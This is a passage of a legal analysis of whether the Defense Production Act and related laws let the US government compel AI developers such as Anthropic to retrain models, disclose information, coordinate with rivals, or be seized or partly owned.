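The government's best argument for compelled retraining comes from the DPA's definition of "services", which includes the "development" of a critical technology item. Training a model is development, and frontier developers do it routinely. Anthropic had also supplied models dedicated to national security work. In 2025, the company worked with its partners to make Claude usable for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention after the commercial version refused some of the agency's requests. The government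 could argue that retraining is another adjustment of this kind.

Anthropic would reply that the definition only describes what counts as a service, and doesn't mean the company performs every such service. The DPAS rules let a supplier reject an order "for a service not performed" unless Commerce directs otherwise. The court also said that engineers can't update Claude as they would ordinary software and have to train a new model to replace the old one, which supports Anthropic's argument. The government could point out that Anthropic regularly replaces its models, so a new set of weights isn't necessarily a new product. The better test is probably whether the company offers anybody a model with those safeguards removed.

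An order to switch off a blocking filter that runs alongside a model would fall between these cases. The weights would stay the same, but engineers would have to change the software around them. If the company already switches the filter off for some customers, it could hardly claim that it doesn't provide that service.

Baker found that lawyers could read the text either way on an older question, whether the Act covers products a company doesn't make. The President may require "performance under contracts or orders", and the word "under" suggests that a contract already exists. But the same sentence also lets him require "acceptance", which suggests a new one. Emergency management officials had held that companies must accept new contracts even for things they don't ordinarily make. During the pandemic the government settled the question case by case, as with General Motors and ventilators.

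Rozenshtein cites Baker for the view that the statute's text doesn't go as far as those officials claimed, but Baker was more cautious. He wrote that if Congress wants companies to accept orders for unfamiliar products, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law", along with rules on liability and risk. This is advice to Congress about an ambiguous statute, and a judge could still read the ambiguity in the government's favour.

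*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (Bullock et al., LawAI, 2024) considers the opposite use of Title I: holding dangerous AI development back, for instance by allocating chips only to companies that met licensing requirements. It argues that the wording could support a broad range of actions, but calls this one "unprecedentedly aggressive" and unlikely. It notes that during the pandemic the government used priority orders for their traditional purpose of getting companies to produce more. An order to strip out safeguards would raise the same difficulty, because it would use a law about supply to control how a product behaves.

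### How much the tariff decision helps a company

Four days before Hegseth met Amodei, six Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that an old emergency law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, didn't authorize President Trump's tariffs, although it lets the President "regulate" imports in an emergency. The case drew attention to the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear words from Congress before they accept an executive claim to vast economic or political power. Courts are especially wary when officials have never used the statute that way.

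Rozenshtein writes that the Court used the doctrine to strike down the tariffs, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion that relied on it. The other three justices in the majority, Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Justice Kavanaugh, in a dissent joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, argued that the doctrine doesn't apply to foreign affairs. The three dissenters might say the same about military supply.

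The comparison with the DPA is also imperfect because the DPA explicitly authorizes compulsion, whereas the tariff statute didn't mention tariffs and the President had to find the whole power in a general verb. The DPA lets the President set conditions on how services are distributed and require companies to accept contracts, so a court couldn't easily say that Congress had never considered giving him power to order companies to act. The dispute would be over how far that power goes.

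The size of the power depends on how judges describe it. An order changing two clauses in one supplier's contract, worth up to $200 million, isn't a vast economic measure. But the government's reasoning would let it rewrite the terms of sale of any product useful for defense, and a judge might treat that broader power as what the government is claiming. The company's argument would be stronger against an order to retrain its model, because a power to redesign any company's product would be larger still, and the government would be basing it on one word in a definition.

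A developer would therefore be unwise to rely on the doctrine alone. A better argument, which Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson made about tariffs, is that an ordinary reading of the statute is enough. On that reading, "conditions" takes its meaning from "allocate", and "acceptance" serves Congress's stated purpose of securing priority for defense orders.

### The comparison with Apple

The government has tried before to make a technology company weaken its product's protections. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped its request in March after getting into the phone with outside help.

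In a separate New York case, another magistrate judge refused to make Apple unlock a drug suspect's phone, even though Apple could already bypass its older operating system and didn't need to create a new product. He wrote that the government wanted a court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The government later got the passcode and dropped its appeal. No appeals court decided either case.

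Both requests rested on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to do their work. Unlike that law, the DPA gives agencies power to direct industry, so the government would start from a stronger position against an AI developer than the FBI had against Apple. The FBI also had to ask a court for each order, whereas an official with DPA authority can issue one directly and leave the company to challenge it.

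The cases still help a developer resisting retraining, because they show that a judge may refuse to find a duty to assist in general language, even in a criminal investigation with a warrant. The FBI's stated aim of opening particular phones was also narrower than retraining a model that could go into military use for years. Baker thought the Apple litigation might be both "the model and the deterrent" for a fight over the DPA. He wanted someone to test the Act's limits before a crisis, and preferred that Congress settle them.

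### What a company could do about an order

Hegseth gave Anthropic three days. An ordinary rated order would have given it two or three weeks to reply. In that time, the company could have rejected the order in writing, on the ground that the Pentagon wouldn't accept its regular terms or wanted a service it didn't perform. A company that rejects an order under the rules isn't disobeying it, but it would face a harder choice if Commerce directed it to accept.

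The company could then comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which would suspend the government's order while the judge considered the case. Rozenshtein reports that Bullock thinks this is the most likely path, because the DPA makes disobedience a crime. Judges can sometimes grant a restraining order within days. According to Baker, the Act gives federal district courts jurisdiction over these disputes, but most of the important cases date from the 1950s.

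How well a court challenge works depends on what the government demands. If the government removed two contractual limits and later lost in court, the judge could restore them but couldn't undo anything the military had done in the meantime. Retraining a model would take time, which would give the court longer to act. But Anthropic couldn't disable the model once the Pentagon had a copy, so the company would want a ruling before delivering it.

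A company that refused outright would risk prosecution in the hope that a court would find the order invalid. Hegseth's own statements would help Anthropic's defence. He had said that he had many other vendors, which makes it harder to call an order to Anthropic necessary, although the Act also allows orders that are merely "appropriate". His threat to label the company a security risk would also weaken the government's case, because using the DPA would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed.

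Amodei repeatedly said that Anthropic would help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the company was prepared to lose the contract. A company can walk away from an ordinary negotiation, and the DPA threat was serious because it would have removed that option.

A threat can also work where an order might fail in court. Until officials issue an order, a judge usually has nothing to suspend, and the company must guess which power they will use and how far they will go. Meanwhile, its competitors can take the business. By the time of the ultimatum, Elon Musk's company xAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and Google and OpenAI were negotiating, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic refuses Pentagon demand to loosen military AI restrictions*. Dodge told Grantham-Philips that the administration was counting on such pressures to make Anthropic give in.

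Officials can use the same leverage with less hostility. Baker describes how the Biden administration got much of what it wanted for vaccine production by consulting companies and placing priority orders, without invoking the allocation power. Those companies broadly shared the government's aim, whereas Anthropic objected to it and the threat failed. This doesn't show that such threats usually fail, since a company that gives in privately has little reason to disclose it.

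Threats also put congressional support for the Act at risk, and the government needs Congress to keep renewing it. The day after the meeting, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the DPA as a weapon against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) reports that within a week, Representative Sam Liccardo was planning an amendment to the Act in response to the dispute.

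## Can the DPA make an AI company disclose what it is building or coordinate with its rivals?

Hegseth's threat against Anthropic appears to have rested on Title I of the DPA, which lets officials compel supply. Title VII contains two milder powers. Section 705 lets officials require a company to provide information. Section 708 lets competitors make plans together without breaking antitrust law if they participate voluntarily and officials supervise them.

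### What officials can demand to know

Section 705 of the DPA (50 U.S.C. 4555) lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require a company to keep records and write reports, and he can inspect its books, premises and property and take sworn testimony. The power covers "any person", so officials can also question a cloud provider about a developer that rents its chips.

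The information must be necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act, and the President decides "in his discretion" whether it is. In 2003 Congress added that he may gather information to study whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS runs many such studies by sending questionnaires to the companies in a sector. In November 2026 BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on what is holding back industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America.

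Before officials use the power, someone with authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry. Officials must also be sure that no federal "or other responsible agency" already has adequate data. A developer that files the same facts with a state regulator could therefore argue that Commerce should look there first. A company can keep its original documents on its premises if it supplies certified copies, and a witness under subpoena may bring a lawyer.

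If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to enforce it, and disobeying the court is contempt. Wilfully refusing to comply with the subpoena is also a crime, with the same maximum penalty as under Title I. A developer that waits for the government to go to court can raise its objections there, but it runs some risk of prosecution.

The company can ask officials to treat its answers as confidential. Officials then may not publish or disclose the information unless the President determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule commits a crime.

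It is less clear whether the rule stops Commerce from passing a developer's answers to the Pentagon. A paragraph that Congress added in 1953 and removed in 1992 barred disclosure of certain price-control records "to another Federal agency", with a few exceptions. The general rule does not include those words, so officials could argue that it allows sharing within the government. A developer in a contract dispute with the Pentagon would want to know this before giving Commerce details of its next model.

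Officials might also try to use section 705 to get a copy of the model weights. A file of weights is a record in the ordinary sense, and the power to inspect "property" is broad. But a copy of the weights is a working model, and Congress wrote the section to let officials gather information, not acquire a company's product. Officials could more easily defend a demand to examine the weights on the developer's premises than a demand for a copy.

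Section 705 is not among the provisions that the Congressional Research Service lists as permanent, so it will expire with most of the Act on 11 December unless Congress extends it. Yet under the section's own text, the President keeps the power for two years after the Act lapses, which would be pointless if the power ended on the same day. This probably means that officials could still investigate earlier conduct and orders, but would struggle to justify a new reporting programme because they would have little left to administer.

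### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden applied this power to AI in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. He told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for powerful general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, public health or safety. They had to report:

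- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against interference;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were protecting them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harmful things, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The order did not require developers to hand over their model weights.

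Until Commerce set its own definitions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting every addition and multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data centre, had fast enough connections and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the threshold for a general model in about 12 days, or about 29 days at 40 per cent of that speed, which is closer to what training runs achieve.

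In September 2024, after a pilot survey, BIS proposed a regulation to require the reports every quarter. A company would have told BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer BIS's questions. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

Republicans objected that Biden was stretching a law about defense production. A House subcommittee held a hearing in March 2024 titled "White House Overreach on AI", and Rozenshtein recalls the same charge when he compares the reporting duty with Hegseth's much more coercive threat. The legal objection is that section 705 exists to help officials run the rest of the Act. A survey of how many missile parts a factory can make clearly does that, but it is harder to argue that a standing duty to report safety tests on a commercial chatbot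 does, especially when no official plans to buy or ration the chatbot.

BIS answered that the government needed to know what the industry could do, and how safe and reliable its models were, before the defense industry came to depend on them. The 2003 amendment supports collecting information on training runs, computing clusters and the security of weights, which all affect what American industry can supply. The case for collecting red-team results is weaker, because a test of whether a model helps an amateur make a pathogen measures a danger to the public more than a capacity to support the military. However, the Act's definition of national defense also includes emergency preparedness and protecting critical infrastructure.

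The courts never settled the argument. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. Section 705 did not change, so he or a later president could restore the duty without new legislation. Outsiders might not notice a narrower use of the power, because officials can send one developer a subpoena or questionnaire without publishing it, and can keep the answers confidential.

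Under Biden's order, a developer that reported a planned training run could start it on schedule even if officials objected, because Section 705 gives them no power to approve or stop the run. Section 706 lets the government ask a court to forbid violations of the Act, but training a model isn't a violation. The power to demand reports also does not clearly include the power to make a company run tests it would not otherwise run. Some developers voluntarily let federal testers examine models before release.

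A developer's reports can still make other powers easier to use. If they show how many chips the developer has and when its next model will be ready, an official can write a rated order that the developer can't reject for lack of capacity, or prepare an export restriction before the release date. Each of these steps would need its own legal authority.

### How rivals can coordinate lawfully

Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading AI developers agreed among themselves to delay their next models, the Justice Department or their customers could sue. Section 708 of the DPA (50 U.S.C. 4558) offers them a defence if they coordinate through a "voluntary agreement" that the government has initiated and approved. As the U.S. Code sets it out, the process has several stages:

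1. The President finds that circumstances may directly threaten the national defense or the programmes that prepare for it.
2. He or a Senate-confirmed official takes charge. The official must consult the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at least ten days before talking to companies, and needs the Attorney General's approval to begin.
3. The official issues rules for making and carrying out agreements, again with the Attorney General's approval.
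4. The companies draft the agreement at meetings that the official or a delegate chairs. The Attorney General and the FTC chairman, or their delegates, also attend. Officials announce each meeting a week ahead and keep a full transcript.
5. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The Attorney General must then find that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor the absence of one would reasonably achieve the purpose.

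The public may attend the meetings and read the transcripts, except where the discussion involves classified matters, trade secrets or other protected subjects. An agreement lasts five years, and officials can renew it. The companies can then adopt "plans of action", documents describing how they will carry out the agreement.

A company that relies on the antitrust defence must prove that it followed the rules, that its conduct was within the scope of the agreement, and that the government was actively supervising. It loses the defence if the other side shows that it acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law. The company also has a defence against claims for breach of contract, but only if action under the agreement during an emergency was the main cause of the breach. It must still do what it can to reduce the customer's losses.

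Section 708 authorizes companies to make agreements but gives officials no power to impose one, so a company must consent to take part. A company that stays out violates nothing, so the government can't prosecute it or obtain an injunction to make it join. The main inducement to join is the antitrust defence, which is of little use to a company that doesn't want to work with its rivals.

### The munitions memorandum of June 2026

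President Trump began this process for the munitions industry in a memorandum of 11 June, which the Federal Register (2026) published six days later. He found that limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and other bottlenecks might impair the country's ability to produce munitions and missiles. He then delegated to Hegseth the power to arrange voluntary agreements, on condition that Hegseth consult the Attorney General and the FTC and obtain the necessary approval.

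The war with Iran had made the problem more urgent. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* cites an April analysis by the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, which found the United States might have used more than half of its stock of four critical munitions. Hegseth denied there was a crisis. But Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, had been working on a voluntary agreement since about September 2025, well before the memorandum.

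Cadenazzi wanted the companies to discuss their workforces, engineering, materials, electronics, and the procedures for certifying parts (Edwards 2026, *Michael Cadenazzi*). He also hoped suppliers would help find ways to make more solid rocket motors. "These conversations can't happen across companies unless we provide the framework for it," he told reporters. For example, two missile makers that depend on the same small supplier may be wary of comparing production plans, because those plans reveal what each can offer when they next compete for a contract.

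The memorandum did not itself create an agreement or order any company to produce more. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) reported that it wasn't immediately clear what the agreements would add to the Pentagon's existing dealings with its contractors. A contractor can already tell the Pentagon about its bottlenecks in private, but section 708 gives it a safer way to tell its competitors about them.

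### What AI developers could agree on

Trump's finding concerns munitions, so officials would need a separate finding for an agreement among AI developers. They could cite the theft of model weights by a hostile state, or the use of models to attack power and water systems. Until 2009, the section tied agreements to preparedness programmes and to expanding production beyond essential civilian needs, which would have suited agreements on missile production much better than agreements on AI safety. Since then, an agreement need only "help provide for the national defense".

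Shared security standards would be the easiest subject for an agreement. Developers could agree on minimum protections for model weights, warn one another about attempted thefts, and compare methods of screening staff. The Attorney General would still have to explain why published government standards weren't enough. One good answer is that a developer may not want to describe an attack to its competitors without legal protection, and a standard written without those details would be out of date.

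An agreement on testing could go further. Suppose one developer finds a method that makes its model write working attacks on industrial control systems, and suspects that the same method works on other companies' models. Under a plan of action, it could tell the others at once, and they could all run the same test and report the results to a federal official. They might also agree not to release a model that fails. That promise would restrict competition more than sharing the test would, so the companies would want the agreement to state it expressly.

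An agreement on pacing would be the hardest to justify. If five developers promised not to start any training run above a certain size for six months, they would be jointly limiting output, which is the sort of conduct antitrust law exists to prevent. The best argument for such a promise is that a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind, so a less restrictive arrangement wouldn't work. But officials would have to explain how slower progress helps national defense when foreign developers, and American ones outside the agreement, could carry on. The Attorney General could reasonably refuse to make the finding.

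The process would also take time. If the department had to write its own rules, it would ordinarily have to allow at least 30 days for public comment, wait another 30 between publishing the final rules and putting them into effect, and then give a week's notice of the first drafting meeting. It could save time by using existing rules for these agreements, such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency's. After an event that damages critical infrastructure, the President can also personally waive the requirement to consult the Attorney General and the FTC in advance. The Act's text doesn't extend that waiver to the separate requirement for the Attorney General's approval.

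An agreement could not bind a developer that refused to sign, and it would not excuse the signatories from export controls or privacy law. It also would not protect side deals on prices or who serves which customers. Two market leaders might not be able to make one alone, because participants must be "reasonably representative" of their industry or their part of it.

Officials keep considerable influence over a voluntary agreement once it is running. They may attend the meetings and inspect the participants' records of the work. Either the official in charge or the Attorney General can also modify or end the agreement at any time, after consulting the other and the FTC. A developer can't be prosecuted under the DPA simply for declining to follow a change, but if it keeps coordinating with its rivals under the old terms, it loses the antitrust defence for what it does from then on. Officials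 could therefore decide which joint work the defence covers, but each company would remain free to build and sell its models on its own.

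## Do the emergency production laws let the government own, manage or seize an AI company?

A developer that fills a rated order, answers a subpoena or joins a voluntary agreement under the DPA keeps its owners and managers. The DPA no longer lets the government take property, such as the servers that hold a model. Two other statutes still let the President seize a plant whose owner refuses a military order, but Congress wrote them with factories in mind. Officials are more likely to gain influence over an AI company's management when the company wants something from them, such as public money or approval for a foreign investment.

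### The power that lapsed in 1953

The original Act had a separate title for taking property. Under section 201 of the U.S. Congress' *Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950), the President could requisition equipment, supplies and component parts, as well as the materials and facilities needed to make, service or operate them. He could take the property itself or only the use of it, but he first had to determine that:

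- the national defense needed the property;
- the need was too urgent to allow for delay or for finding another source of supply;
- the government had exhausted all other means of obtaining the property's use on fair and reasonable terms.

The President also set the compensation. An owner who thought it too low received 75 per cent at once and could sue for more.

Congress let this power end in 1953, and the 2014 edition of the U.S. Code's *Defense Production Act of 1950* lists the section as repealed. A 1940 law let the President requisition certain military materials whose export the government had banned or restricted, but it has also terminated, according to the U.S. Code's *Requisition of Military Equipment, Materials and Supplies* (2000).

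The lapse of Title II could affect how a court reads the allocation power. In 1950 Congress put allocation in Title I and requisition in Title II, and it required findings and a compensation procedure only for requisition. If "allocate" had already allowed the President to take a company's property, he would have had little use for Title II. A developer could make this argument against an allocation order to surrender its model weights. The government could reply that it was buying a copy and leaving the developer with the original. That reply is reasonable if the government wants a licence to run the model, but weaker if it wants to own the model or stop the developer from using it.

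### The steel seizure

President Truman tried to take over the steel industry without using either of the seizure laws then in force. In late 1951, steel companies and their workers' union could not agree on a new contract, and the union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, and Truman believed a stoppage would endanger them. A few hours before the deadline, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running.

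Truman's order, which the Supreme Court reprinted with its decision, did not transfer ownership. Sawyer, a cabinet officer, told the companies' presidents to run their own mills as operating managers for the United States. They still handled the money and could pay dividends, but Sawyer could set the terms of employment and overrule them on other matters.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge blocked the seizure on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day. On 2 June, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure.

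Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. One was the DPA's requisition title, which the government called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. The other was a section of the Selective Service Act that is still in force. In 1947, Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize businesses in labour emergencies. Black held that Truman's role as commander in chief didn't allow him to take private property to keep labour disputes from stopping production.

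The government had also argued that the companies could wait and claim compensation later. The Court disagreed, partly because the harm from the government running a private business is hard to measure. A frontier developer could make the same argument about losing control of a model, even for a few months.

Black's rule is stricter than the one most of the justices supported. Only he and Justice William Douglas insisted on specific authority in a statute or the Constitution, according to the encyclopedia entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Courts have since relied more on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, which warns that broad and undefined presidential powers have practical advantages but also carry grave dangers. He sorted presidential acts into three categories, which the online textbook Open Casebook quotes:

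1. Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The President's authority is then at its maximum.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The President must rely on his own powers, in a "zone of twilight" where his authority and that of Congress may overlap.
3. The act conflicts with what Congress has said or implied. The President's power is then "at its lowest ebb".

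Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had already laid down its own procedures for seizing property.

An order to take over an AI company without statutory support would probably fall in the third category too. Congress let the general requisition power expire and kept two narrower seizure laws, both with conditions. A President who ignored those conditions would be doing roughly what Truman did. The government would argue for the second category, since Congress has never voted on whether to allow the seizure of an AI developer. Congress also let the requisition power lapse as the Korean War was ending, which isn't the same as forbidding its use in every later emergency.

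Even if a court accepted that argument, the President would still need a power of his own. His claim to one would be strongest in a physical emergency. If a model were directing an attack on the power grid, disconnecting its servers would look more like defending the country than settling a business dispute. Such an emergency would not justify running the company for months afterwards, or taking it over because its managers had refused a contract.

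### The two seizure laws that remain

*Utilization of industry* (50 U.S.C. 3816) is the Selective Service Act provision that Truman declined to use. It doesn't require a war. *Industrial mobilization* is section 4882 of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code that covers the armed forces. Older writing calls it section 2538, its number until Congress's 2021 renumbering took effect in 2022.

| | 50 U.S.C. 3816 | 10 U.S.C. 4882 |
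|---|---|---|
| When officials can use it | When the President finds that prompt delivery is in the interest of national security | In time of war or when war is imminent |
| What they can order | "Articles or materials" that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces, or for the atomic energy programme | "Necessary products or materials" that the company usually makes or could make |
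| What the President can seize after a refusal | A "plant, mine, or other facility" of the company | A plant that makes arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies" for the armed forces, or could readily be converted to do so |
| Delay for large orders | 60 days of congressional session if payments exceed $25 million | None |
| Maximum prison term for disobedience | Three years | Three years |

Under both laws, the President can seize a plant only after the company has refused or failed to carry out an order. Refusing to make the kind or quality of goods ordered is enough. Section 3816 also treats a facility as capable of producing an item if the President decides it can be "readily converted" to do so. For an AI developer, the obvious example of conversion is retraining a model. A developer whose only defence was that it had never made such a model would therefore have a weaker case than under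 the DPAS rules.

The developer could argue more convincingly that section 3816 doesn't cover what officials had ordered. Title I of the DPA covers services, but section 3816 refers only to articles and materials, and a developer that supplies remote access sells a service. If the Pentagon instead ordered a copy of the weights on a set of drives, the government could call the drives and their contents an article. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade law meant material things and did not include digital files sent over the internet. That decision would help the developer, though another court could read section 3816 differently.

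The government has a stronger argument under section 4882, because "products" and "supplies" can more naturally include software. Federal purchasing rules define supplies as all property except land. But the President can seize only a plant that manufactures such supplies, so a judge would have to accept that training or running a model in a data centre counts as manufacturing.

Judges disagreed about this kind of wording in a wartime case. In December 1944 President Roosevelt had the Army take over property of Montgomery Ward, a retailer that had defied the War Labor Board. He used a law that covered plants and facilities for manufacturing, producing or mining articles or materials useful to the war. A district judge held that a company that sold goods did not produce them. An appeals court read "production" more broadly and reversed him, but the Supreme Court set that ruling aside after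 the government returned the property. The case left no binding answer, though it suggests that some judges will read industrial terms broadly in wartime.

Seizure is also harder when the developer doesn't own the data centre its model runs in. Section 3816 lets the President seize a facility "of such person", meaning the one who refused the order. If a developer refused an order but its model ran in a cloud company's data centre, the President couldn't seize the data centre unless the cloud company had also refused an order. Section 4882 requires the refusal to come from whoever owns or operates the plant, and a developer that rents chips by the hour doesn't clearly do either.

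Section 3816 would also be slow for a large contract. Officials must notify the armed services committees of any order requiring payments above $25 million, then wait for 60 days of continuous session. The count leaves out days when either house is in recess for more than three days, so the wait could last several months. The $394 million year of model access in the earlier example would far exceed the limit, as would a contract the size of Anthropic's. The section also lets either house veto the order by resolution. The Supreme Court struck down one-house vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so the veto is almost certainly invalid, but the notice and waiting requirements could well remain in force.

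Section 4882 has no such delay, and events in 2026 raised the question of whether the country was in a "time of war", which triggers it. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, about when Anthropic's deadline expired, and the conflict was still disrupting energy shipments in October, as The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports. The government would say that this was plainly a time of war, and the company would reply that Congress had not declared one. During the Vietnam War, the highest military court held that the same phrase required a declaration before the military could try civilians, but not for the time limit on prosecuting absent soldiers. A court would probably consider the purpose of section 4882, which is to supply troops in combat, and that favours the government's reading.

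In 1918 the War Department used this law's 1916 predecessor to take over the Smith & Wesson revolver factory in Massachusetts, after the company rejected a labour board's decision. There is no well-known seizure under either section in its current form.

If the President overcame all these obstacles, he would get possession of a facility and the right to operate it for the government's needs, and would owe the owner a fair rental. He would not get the company's shares or the power to appoint its directors, and neither law makes employees stay. Truman could rely on the steelworkers, who wanted to keep working but on better terms. A seized AI laboratory might have its chips, and even its weights, but could lose the researchers who know how to improve the model.

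### Buying influence with public money

Title III of the DPA lets officials offer a company money. The company can refuse, but if it accepts, it may have to give the government shares or make promises in return.

In July 2025 MP Materials, which mines rare earth elements in California, announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock and was set to become its largest shareholder. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission cite section 303 of the DPA as the authority for the investment. That section lets the President "make provision" for purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies, but it doesn't explicitly mention buying part of a company. The government can argue that buying shares is a form of purchase that finances new production. The opposing argument is that section 303 concerns buying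 what companies make, and that Congress would have mentioned ownership if it had intended to allow the government to buy shares.

A challenge might never reach a judge, because the company that took the money has no reason to complain. A competitor or taxpayer would first have to show that the deal had harmed them in a way that a court could remedy. Congress is better placed to set limits. The DPA Modernization Act, the House bill that would also rewrite Title I, would permit equity investments under section 303 but restrict them. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives:

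- the government's total holding must stay below 15 per cent of the company;
- officials must first report to Congress that the company can't raise more equity privately on commercially reasonable terms;
- they must send Congress the deal documents within 10 days, including any governance rights;
- they must try to sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible, taking national security into account.

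The cap would have affected the MP Materials deal, in which the Pentagon's preferred shares and warrants could convert into about 15 per cent of the company. The private-capital test would matter more to a frontier developer, since investors have been eager to fund the leading companies. But the limits apply only to shares that officials acquire under section 303, so they wouldn't stop officials from acquiring a stake under another law.

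The government acquired nearly 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel by converting $11.1 billion in CHIPS Act funding into shares, but received no board seats (Thubron, 2026). *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) also describes preliminary talks in June 2026 about AI companies voluntarily giving the government shares, with the returns possibly going to American households. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly raised the idea with Trump the year before, while Anthropic was reportedly not involved. Trump told reporters that the public would become partners "in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). In October, asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

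Title III would not let the president take shares from a company that refused. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed compulsory transfers of 50 per cent of leading AI companies and plans to introduce legislation to require them, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes*.

The size of AI companies also limits what the government can buy under Title III. If a developer were worth $800 billion, the entire $30.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for DPA spending in 2027 would buy less than 4 per cent of it. Even a larger stake might give the government little power, because a trust that Anthropic set up can elect a majority of Anthropic's board, and OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. To have a say in either company, the government would have to negotiate for specific rights, such as a board seat or a veto, instead of relying on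 shareholder votes.

Loans and purchase commitments can carry conditions too. The administration has been willing to use Title III widely. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes payments for a gas pipeline, power lines and coal plants. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, criticizes presidents of both parties for turning the Act into a general tool of economic intervention.

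The government could make a similar deal over computing power. To use section 303, the President must ordinarily find that industry can't otherwise supply something essential to national defense in time, and he could plausibly make that finding about secure data centres. He can also waive several of the section's requirements in a national emergency or to prevent a severe shortfall, as presidents have regularly done. In return for help with a data centre, the Pentagon could ask for reserved capacity, security inspections or a promise to accept "any lawful use", though a developer with other sources of money could decline.

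### Foreign investment gives officials a way into the boardroom

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments chaired by the Treasury Secretary, has more power over corporate governance than the rest of the DPA gives anyone. It works under section 721 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4565), one of the few provisions that do not expire.

CFIUS can act only on a "covered transaction". One kind is a deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business. Another is a smaller foreign investment in a business that deals with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The smaller investment counts only if it gives the investor a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information or a role in important decisions.

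A frontier developer could qualify as a sensitive business even though Commerce has removed model weights from its control list. The developer may work with other technology on the list. If it runs a chatbot, it may also hold identifiable health information about more than a million people, which meets one of the tests for sensitive data.

A full review normally takes up to 90 days. If CFIUS finds a risk, it can negotiate or impose conditions, usually in a national security agreement. Its annual reports describe conditions such as restricting access to technology, creating a security committee and appointing a government-approved director or security officer. If conditions won't solve the problem, the President can prohibit the deal or, after it has closed, order the investor to sell. CFIUS often gets the investor to sell without a presidential order. In 2019 it pressed the Chinese company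 Kunlun to sell the dating app Grindr, which Kunlun had bought without asking for a review, and Kunlun did so the next year. The statute bars courts from reviewing the President's decision itself, though *Ralls v. CFIUS* gives companies some procedural protection.

The government gained a veto over some of U.S. Steel's decisions when Nippon Steel of Japan bought the company for nearly $15 billion in 2025. President Biden had blocked the deal that January. Trump allowed it in June after the companies signed a national security agreement and gave the government a "golden share", a single share with special rights. The share lets the government name one director, and U.S. Steel needs the President's consent to move its headquarters, shift production abroad, cut promised investment or close certain plants early. In September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its works in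 Granite City, Illinois, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned that Trump would use his veto.

The golden share gives the government some control over production decisions and the choice of a director, while ownership stays private. Section 721 doesn't mention golden shares, but it broadly allows agreements and conditions, and both companies consented because they wanted the deal. No court has decided whether the government could have imposed these terms without their consent.

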